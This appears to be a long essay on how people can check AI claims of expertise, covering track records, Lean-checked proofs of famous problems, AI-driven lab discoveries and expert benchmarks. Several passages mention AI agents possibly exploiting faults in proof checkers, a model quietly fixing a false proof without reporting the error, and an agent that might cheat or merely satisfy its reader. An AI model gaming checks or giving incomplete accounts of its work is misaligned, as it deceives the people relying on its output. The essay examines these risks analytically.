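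Agreement among experts adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. Endorsements from five such experts, if independent, multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. If the other four follow the first, the factor is still 4. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, and a thousand copies of one model are an even clearer example. Models from different companies are more independent than copies, but they learn from much of the same text and probably share some mistakes.

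Credentials depend on examiners who have mastered the subject. A medical degree shows that a doctor knows what her teachers think a doctor should know, but examiners cannot certify knowledge beyond their own in the same way.

Evidence of bias is harder to get when the expert is an AI model. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can learn who paid for a study, and she can see that an AI company profits when people trust its model. But evaluators find it very difficult to determine whether the model itself has a motive that distorts its advice.

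Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise, and they are also the evidence that carries over best from human experts to AI. Predicting whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 takes special knowledge, but anyone there that day can look up and check. A novice can therefore tell that someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something she doesn't, without becoming an astronomer herself. She can often check an AI's record more thoroughly than a human's. Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to look into an expert witness's past predictions, but an evaluator can ask a model thousands of questions in a day and score the answers as events resolve.

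A track record is evidence about the system that produced it, however, and developers replace their models often. Goldman would let a novice trust the students of proven experts because they learned the same methods. A new model built much like its predecessor may deserve similar credit, but developers can change a great deal between versions, so the new one has to be tested again. Retesting causes only a short delay when questions resolve within weeks, but an adviser on ten-year strategy would be out of date before it had any record.

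## Mathematical proofs that computers have checked and people have not followed

A mathematical proof is right or wrong whoever produced it, whereas a track record is evidence about one version of a system. This makes mathematics the clearest case of AI output that people can test without being able to follow it. In September and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs of two of the most famous open problems in the field, and computer programs have checked every step of both. In October, OpenAI announced a third proof, which it has shown only to a committee.

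Lean, the software that checked these proofs, can show whether a theorem is true, but not whether the written argument for it is right, whether anyone understands that argument, or whether the system found it without help.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first defines a number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. She then supposes that a and b are even, so that a = r + r and b = s + s for some r and s. To show that a + b is even, she has to name a suitable k, and she names r + s. The remaining equation, (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s), follows from rules of addition that other people have already proved in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

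Users rarely write out every step. They use commands that search for the steps, or ask an AI model to write the whole proof. These tools don't have to be reliable, because Lean assembles what they produce into a complete proof made of elementary steps and passes it to a small program, the kernel, which accepts it only if each step obeys fixed rules. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, adds that anyone can export a finished proof and check it with separate software.

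That option matters because a fault in the kernel could let a false proof through. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, people found very few such faults for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026 and the number briefly jumped. Some also worried that an AI agent might exploit a fault in the checker instead of proving a hard theorem, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Developers responded by writing more checkers, since a fault in one is unlikely to recur in another, and a public collection now holds 36. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect argument.

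A proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another makes related objects equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third picks a member from any collection that isn't empty, without specifying which. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so it would be easy to catch anyone who cheated by declaring the desired result as a new axiom. The same command also shows whether a proof is unfinished. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that a user who lacks a proof can type the word "sorry" and continue, and Lean will accept results that depend on the missing proof but mark them as incomplete.

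### What a person still has to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this statement is a translation of the theorem people care about, and that a person has to read it to check that the two match.

In June 2026, someone advertised a Lean proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to PostQuantum, the project defined its main statement as "True", which is trivial to prove in Lean, so proving it did not show that P equals NP. A reader exposed the trick the next day.

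A theorem's statement can also contain assumptions that the list of axioms doesn't show. *On the number of elite primes* (2026), a number theory paper, comes with 110 theorems checked in Lean, all resting on the three standard axioms. But some of these theorems assume two consequences of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and a reader who looked only at the axioms would think they were unconditional. The paper states these assumptions, and also notes that the Lean code proves one lemma differently from the text.

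Once Lean has checked a proof, a person needs to read only the statement it proves and the definitions that statement uses. That person still has to know both Lean and the subject.

### Navier–Stokes in September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether, in these equations, a three-dimensional fluid that starts moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, and it offers $1 million for solving each.

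OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a blowup, with a written proof and a Lean version. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had worked on it. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, the agents reached the answer after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean code. The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and an outside force pushes it. Clay's rules allow such a force, but the result left open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

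Outside mathematicians then ran the code. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it compiled as expected and that the community had therefore agreed that the result was correct. The 166-page paper contributed little to this agreement because several mathematicians who looked at it found it nearly unreadable. Clay announced on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review.

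### Four derivatives in the paper, five in the code

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) finds that the Lean code proves different intermediate results from the paper that many people assumed it translated. Checking the code therefore did not also check the paper's proof.

Their first example is Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. It concerns a smooth function F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined, and an equation Nφ = F, in which N measures the rate of change in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the solution φ = N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are

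paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs control of four more derivatives of F, and the code needs five.

The numbers come from splitting F into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has s derivatives under control, the wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/(1 + |k|)ˢ. Solving the equation can enlarge that wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ. If s is m + 4, these two steps use m + 1 of the powers, so each wave contributes at most about 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of frequencies at a distance of roughly r from zero grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which grows without limit. The paper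 therefore uses the smallest whole number that this method allows. The code starts from m + 5, which gives contributions of about 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, one power more than the method needs.

The paper's bound is stronger than the code's, because it controls five extra derivatives and the code's controls only four. So no program has checked Lemma 8.6 as OpenAI printed it, though the calculation above suggests that the printed lemma is right.

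Their second example is harder to dismiss as bookkeeping. One step of the paper shows that two solutions of the equations must be the same, using a bound on an effect of the pressure far from the centre of the flow. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The code's bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument that avoids a published theorem the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

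The researchers trace such mismatches to the way people set the task. An AI system receives a theorem stated in Lean and a written proof, then revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the written proof. In a toy example, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors and returned a valid proof without mentioning the error. Someone who had submitted the false proof for checking might have believed that it had passed.

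Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They argue that the code gives no assurance about the written argument, which needs the same peer review as any other. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

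They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. The result covers all possible texts, and mathematicians resolve the ambiguities in ordinary papers every day. The practical obstacle is labour, since finding each of the two mismatches took careful reading of both the paper and the code. When asked about the passages they already suspected, Astra pointed to each mismatch in a little over three minutes.

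### A 1,147-page proof that few people have seen

On 26 October, OpenAI announced solutions to three more old problems. It released its model's work on two of them, the Kakeya conjecture (about how little space a needle needs to turn round in) and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem). The third concerned a Millennium problem that asks whether Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists.

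OpenAI has shared the 1,147-page proof only with a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. This caution is reasonable, and Clay's review of Navier–Stokes is also slow. But everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's word and the committee's eventual decision, which is a check by expert judgment. Of the proofs announced that autumn, the public has the least evidence for this one, though OpenAI's record on Navier–Stokes is some reason to take the claim seriously.

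### The Riemann hypothesis in November

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the conjecture, along with a generalised version covering a wider family of functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. A person working full time and reading one line every three seconds would need about seven years to read the code.

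The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It certifies both the formal statement of the hypothesis and the proof, on four grounds. First, the formal statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. Second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Third, two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement, using a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so that no line among the 17 million could have changed what its terms mean. Fourth, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers ran on an inert export, to protect them from any malicious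 code in the original files.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted the 1.48 million declarations on which they depend. He also explains why each formal statement means what it should, including the generalised ones, which the joint statement doesn't certify. He used Claude Code, a product of the company whose proof he was checking. That would be a serious flaw in a review that rested on his opinion, but he published his scripts so that others can repeat every step, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately reached the same verdict.

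Outsiders confirmed in the joint statement of 21 November that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A later article in the same newspaper, written after 24 November, is mistaken in saying that nobody beyond Alpöge's team had reported doing so. Nobody tailored the formal statement to the proof, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published one for Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Software and expert readers have therefore settled, as far as they can, that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis.

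The article's complaint does hold for another paper that Alpöge released on the same day. With Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, he claimed a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, which would be stronger than OpenAI's result. One step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released by 22 November, so nobody else could check the result in full.

### Understanding the proof

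Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called this "frankly completely outrageous". James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but told the *New York Times* that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true. Almost none of them had doubted it. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao gave a similar reason for valuing such problems in an interview quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. He expected a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Even if a proof contains both, mathematicians don't learn them until someone understands it.

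The code's length was a poor guide to how hard the proof would be to follow. Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and explained that the 250,000-page written version he had mentioned was a joke. On 25 November, five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for readers. Rubinstein checked the short edition with six kernels, all of which accepted it. Someone reading three seconds a line could finish the short edition in less than two working weeks, but would still be far from understanding the proof.

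Explanations written for people have come more slowly. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other claims and proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes it as the logical heart of the proof in accessible form. If number theorists agree with that description, people will have begun to follow the argument within two weeks. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also from December, reports Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understood the proof.

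No program can confirm that somebody understands a proof. The best evidence is probably what they can do with it, such as explain it to a seminar, see which parts it doesn't need, or use its ideas on another problem. These tests take time, and experts have to judge most of them.

### Who did the work

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is about where its ideas came from. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been getting close to a solution for some time, partly with OpenAI's tools, and had kept drafts in its coding tool, Codex. On 8 September they released AI-assisted results on related equations, a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set their new model to work on all those still open.

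Buckmaster told NPR that he saw "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about his work than it admitted. He added that "they" might mean the agents rather than a person. OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that an internal investigation found that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. It later credited both men for their concurrent work and offered to recognise their priority on one related problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reads this as a sign that the allegation had substance, but an innocent company might make the same offer to calm a public quarrel.

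The Lean code can't show whether the proof borrowed its main idea, because it would compile either way. The evidence that could is in the 2.7 million messages the agents sent one another, the model's training data, and the records of who or what had access to the Codex drafts, all of which OpenAI holds. An outside investigator with full access might settle the question, but so far only OpenAI, the accused party, has examined the evidence.

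An unsolved problem has no finished solution to leak, but in this case people using OpenAI's products had an unfinished one. OpenAI says its agents also had a smaller advantage, because a company that hears a rumour that a problem has been solved learns where its money may be well spent. NPR estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6 million to $10 million at public prices.

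Credit for the Riemann proof is less disputed but just as hard to divide. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler situation that he already understood. Claude then supplied steps that he had not foreseen, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Because Alpöge is a very strong number theorist who had prepared for the problem since his student days, the result doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone or with an ordinary mathematician. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. If it holds up, it will show that a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI.

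To measure a system's own ability, an evaluator would choose a list of open problems in advance, log everything the system had access to, and count the failures as well as the checked proofs. OpenAI did a small part of this when it disclosed that its whole September effort produced about 300 billion tokens (units of text), including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

### The three views after the proofs

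Manheim expected mathematics to be an exception to his argument about expert graders, and he was right about the truth of theorems. But his argument applies to everything else that mathematicians want to know about a proof. Experts have to judge whether its ideas are new, whether they will be useful elsewhere, and which parts matter, and they couldn't yet do so for OpenAI's paper. A panel asked to grade the paper as a piece of mathematics would have given low marks to a correct solution to a famous problem. Some of those marks would have been deserved because the writing was bad, but it would have been hard to say how many.

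These proofs are the best cases so far for the view that results are enough. Volunteers certified in one day a proof that none of them could have produced or followed. However, the certificate covers only the formal statement and the code, not the paper that most people would read. It also gives only a lower bound on ability, and people's guesses at the upper bound were far off. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

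AI assistance helped most where Lean could check the output. Sernau's team could let Claude rewrite 17 million lines because the kernels would reject any mistake. No kernel checks an explanation in English. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating Lean code back into prose raises the same problem as translating prose into code, since somebody has to confirm that the two match. A guide written with AI help could be clear and persuasive but wrong about how the proof works, even though its readers would be right to believe the theorem.

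A formal check is also one of the few tests in which a system's motives hardly matter. An agent that cared only about getting its code accepted, and was willing to cheat, still had to supply a valid proof unless it could find a fault that every checker shared. This protection covers only the theorem. A reader of an AI-written explanation still has to consider whether the system was trying to inform her or only to satisfy her, which Lean can't check.

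## AI discovery claims in the laboratory sciences and how they were checked

Chemistry and biology have no program like Lean that can accept or reject a discovery. Somebody has to make the crystal or test the enzyme and then interpret the measurements. AI systems have contributed to many claimed discoveries in these fields since 2023, and critics have asked whether the results were correct, new or useful, and whether the AI did the work. Of these questions, experiments are best at settling correctness, though interpreting the results sometimes took an expert.

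### Proteins that bind to their targets

In August 2026, Anthropic published laboratory results for protein binders its models designed. A binder is a small protein shaped to attach to a chosen target, and many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the models worked from an initial prompt with minimal human involvement after that. More than a fifth of the designs by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 bound to their targets, although the rate ranged from zero to 90% by target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports successes on 14 of the 15 targets.

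Binding is something an instrument can measure. Researchers describe its strength by the concentration K at which the binder occupies half of the target, so a lower K means a tighter grip. At a concentration c, the occupied share is

c / (c + K).

Investigators tested Claude's best design for a target called RBX1 on the same array as the winner of an earlier open competition. SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* gives a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar for Claude's design and 45 nanomolar for the earlier winner. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, Claude's design would occupy about 72% of the target and the earlier winner about 18%.

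These results are hard to dispute, even though Anthropic and Carterra, which makes the measuring instrument, both benefit from good figures. A sceptic can order the proteins and repeat the test. Two of the targets were newer, but most were standard ones with published binders, so a sceptic might suspect copying. Comparing the designs with the published sequences would check for that. Anthropic claimed only that the proteins bind, and it would take years of trials to find out whether any of them could become a drug.

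### Crystals that exist in a calculation

In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million crystal structures "below the current convex hull", and described this as a tenfold expansion in the stable materials known to humanity (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*).

The convex hull is used to predict whether a compound would break down into others. Suppose two elements, A and B, each have an energy of zero, and a known compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom. A proposed compound A₃B contains the same atoms as a mixture of A and AB, with half coming from each. The mixture's energy is −0.5 per atom, so A₃B should hold together if its energy is −0.6 and will tend to separate into A and AB if its energy is −0.4. The hull consists of the lowest energies that known compounds and their mixtures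 can reach. Each new compound below the hull lowers it, which can leave other candidates above it. This is why Google DeepMind released far fewer than 2.2 million structures. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* gives the number released as 384,938.

GNoME's predictions were checked by calculation, using energies from density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum physics. The calculation ignores heat and gives no method for making the compound. Merchant and colleagues also found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the stable structures in the laboratory. This shows that the list contains real compounds, but the 736 are only about 0.2% of it.

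*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), a critique by two materials chemists, appeared a little over four months after the claims. It welcomed the method but found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. The check relied on expert judgment, and the two chemists were well placed to make it because they knew which sorts of predicted compound chemists would regard as trivial variations or unlikely to form. They could judge examples and patterns in the list, but nobody could judge every entry this way. The list still gave other researchers a large set of candidates to screen, which is valuable but some way short of hundreds of thousands of discoveries.

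Usefulness was the hardest part to test because it depends on the purpose. An experiment can show whether a crystal conducts lithium ions well enough for a battery, but only once someone has thought of using it in one.

### The A-Lab's new materials

On the day Google DeepMind published GNoME, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published results from the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and analyse the products. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, the A-Lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* counts 43, with 36 successes and seven partial successes in which the target was less than half of the product.

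Leeman and co-authors (2024), a group of solid-state chemists, examined all 43 A-Lab products and concluded within about four months that none was a new material. The A-Lab had identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powder at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target. Leeman and co-authors judged that this automated analysis was not yet reliable. They also found that the predictions had neglected disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal.

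For example, one of the targets, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, has the formula of two units of a known compound, ZnCr₂O₄, with one of the four chromium atoms replaced by iron. It is a distinct compound only if the iron atoms sit in their own places in a repeating pattern. If they land at random in chromium's places, the powder is the known compound with some iron mixed in. Iron and chromium scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two arrangements are hard to tell apart. A chemist who knows that these elements readily swap places would suspect the mixture at once.

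Software can do part of this work. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that compared all 43 products with a database of known crystals. Within a few seconds it found a close geometric match for each one, including ZnCr₂O₄ for the target above, and showed that two were already in the database with the same composition. But a compound that closely matches a known structure can still be new if it contains a different element, so chemists have to decide how much difference counts. They also need good measurements to know what the robots made.

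The experiments were done quickly, and the dispute was about how to interpret the results. The chemists were better at reading X-ray patterns than the software that had graded the robots' work. If the software had been better, their objection would have looked much the same to an outsider. The outsider could settle the question by asking for a sharper measurement, such as one using neutrons, which chromium and iron scatter quite differently. The A-Lab's claim to have made new materials did not hold up under re-analysis, but its robots had chosen recipes and made products for more than two weeks with little help.

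### A positive test of a wrong prediction

An experiment can also confirm a prediction that is wrong in an important respect. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes a model trained on 22 million enzymes that predicted the functions of 450 enzymes whose functions were unknown. The results appeared in *Nature Communications*, where the paper received 22,000 views. The researchers tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and found the expected activity in all three.

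The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard then found hundreds of errors. By Thomas's account, 135 of the 450 answers were already in the public database that supplied the training data, and another 148 repeated the same few specific functions implausibly often. One of the three enzymes that had passed a laboratory test was YciO, from the bacterium *E. coli*. The model had predicted that YciO does the same job as TsaC, an enzyme de Crécy-Lagard had studied years earlier. YciO did show that activity in a test tube, but its activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. *E. coli* also can't live without TsaC even when it has YciO, so YciO evidently doesn't do that job in the cell.

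The test-tube result was correct, but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. Removing TsaC and checking whether the cell survives settles the question without relying on anyone's opinion, but it took an expert to know to look for that experiment. Few people would know enough to do the same for all 450 predictions, and the paper attracted far more attention than the corrections did.

### Answers that somebody already had

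In February 2025, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested Google's AI co-scientist on a question his team had answered but not yet published. The system is a group of cooperating agents built on Google's Gemini model. The question was why one family of DNA pieces that travel between bacteria appears in many different species. The team had found that these pieces pick up tails from different viruses, and that each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. They had confirmed this by experiment after about a decade of work. Penadés gave the system a short prompt containing the question, and two days later it returned a list of hypotheses with his team's answer at the top.

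The team could check the answer simply by reading the list because, as in the protein contest CASP, an experiment had already settled the question and the result had been kept private. The claim that the answer was new was weaker. *New Scientist* later reported that the team had published a paper in 2023 describing how these elements take viral tails, and that the system had access to it. The system still had to see that taking tails from several viruses would explain the elements' wide range of hosts. The match is therefore good evidence that the system could complete an argument whose main parts were already published. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system is right, because it covers only one question, which Google chose to publicise.

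Anthropic's enzyme claim raised the same issue, but with no answer fixed in advance to check it against. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced early results from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look.

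An AI agent noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA beside a reverse transcriptase gene. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. It occurs in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the reverse transcriptase gene, a partner gene and a row of repeated units about 200 DNA letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

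Anthropic's own scientists checked that the repeats produce RNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that they first looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA made during a phage infection. The repeats had produced many small RNAs. The scientists then put the repeated DNA into *E. coli*, which also made small RNAs from it. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, but further experiments can settle both questions. The existence of the repeats is hardly in doubt, because anyone can look up the DNA sequences.

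It is less clear whether ART was new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 study in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described such an enzyme in a jumbo phage and the stretch of DNA beside it. By this account, Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats and link them to the enzyme and the partner gene. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

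A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says his group discovered the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes who knew Mestre's work, said many people in the field knew about these systems.

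Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART. Both sides can be right, because Mestre had not published his findings. A search of journals, databases and patents can test whether a result is new to the public record, and software may soon do this better than people. Only specialists who discuss unpublished work could have recognized ART, and nobody outside the company seems to have asked them before the announcement.

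### From a pattern to a tool

Amodei wrote that ART might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who found the results interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Feng Zhang, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released. Neither could say more because nobody knows what ART does.

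Here experts are useful mainly for deciding whether the question is worth testing in a laboratory. Their opinion of ART's promise will matter little once somebody has tried to edit a gene with it. But such experiments can take years, and investors and politicians responded on the first day. Amodei cited the finding in a speech to the UN Security Council, though he described it as preliminary.

### Who did the work

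Anthropic said the agents had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mestre doubts this. He had used Claude for years and given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. He suggests that the model may have learned about his work through training, though he says he can't show this. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more human knowledge and direction than the announcement implied. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' transcripts and says its biologists have no access to them.

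Mestre was struck that Anthropic had analysed the same 2022 infection data that his group had used and shared with Claude. This overlap is weak evidence of copying if the data was one of the few public datasets of RNA from a jumbo-phage infection, because anyone studying the repeats would probably have used it. It would be stronger evidence if there were dozens of such datasets.

Yoon and colleagues offer a kind of evidence missing from the dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof. They report that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and they link this to signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more likely that the agent noticed the pattern for itself, but it doesn't show why the agent was looking there. An agent with a faint memory that jumbo-phage enzymes were interesting might have looked in the same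 place, read the same DNA and produced the same internal signals.

It is also unclear how much the scientists directed the agents. They gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, and the Irish Times found that they had not published the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. If their examples or instructions pointed towards phage enzymes with unusual neighbours, the agents did less of the work than they would have in an open search.

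An evaluator with access could test most of this. She could read the prompts, search the training data for Mestre's text, and repeat Claude's search with different starting examples. She could also use a model whose training ended before he wrote about the repeats. If that model found ART, it would show that Claude had not relied on his text. If it failed, she would learn less, since an older model might be weaker. She could run these tests without understanding reverse transcriptases, but they all require records that Anthropic holds.

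### More candidates than laboratories can test

The A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days, or about 3.4 a day. At that rate, it would need about 309 years to attempt the 384,938 structures that Google DeepMind released, and about 1,765 years for all 2.2 million. A hundred such laboratories could attempt the released structures in about three years, which would be expensive but possible.

Reading the results would be slower. The A-Lab dispute suggests that someone must analyse each product properly. If that takes a chemist one working day per product, a hundred chemists working 250 days a year would need about 15 years. Better software for interpreting X-ray patterns would shorten this, but someone would have to check the software, because inadequately checked software caused the A-Lab errors.

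Estimating what share of GNoME's proposed structures are real would take far less work than testing them all. By the usual approximation for a yes-or-no result, a random sample of about 96 would give that share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. The A-Lab could attempt that many in about a month. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 1,070 structures and ten months. The A-Lab's own 58 targets aren't a random sample, because its researchers chose compounds that their robots could handle in air.

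When a laboratory can't make a predicted crystal, the prediction may be wrong or the recipe may be bad, so the share of predicted crystals it makes is a lower bound on the share that could exist.

Laboratories can test more proteins than crystals at a time. The company Adaptyv Bio, whose benchmark supplied many of the binder targets, expects AI systems to send thousands of designs to automated laboratories and learn from the measurements. One-off experiments are harder to automate. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that robots are not close to doing the fiddly tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

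Until that changes, developers will rely on AI systems to choose what to test. Anthropic's agents narrowed more than 200,000 genes to 20, and the company's announcement was about one of them. Laboratory tests can show what ART does, but they can't show whether the agents chose well unless they include a sample of the genes the agents passed over.

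## Tests written by experts when systems reach expert level

Laboratory work is slow, so most public evidence about AI ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring methods. For difficult subjects, experts write the questions and answers in advance, and a program compares a system's answers with theirs. Unlike a direct check of outcomes, this scoring depends on the experts' answers being right. Errors in the answer key matter little while systems are much weaker than the experts. Near expert level, these errors start to determine the scores, experts run short of harder questions, and graders struggle to judge which of two strong answers is better.

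### How mathematicians wrote FrontierMath

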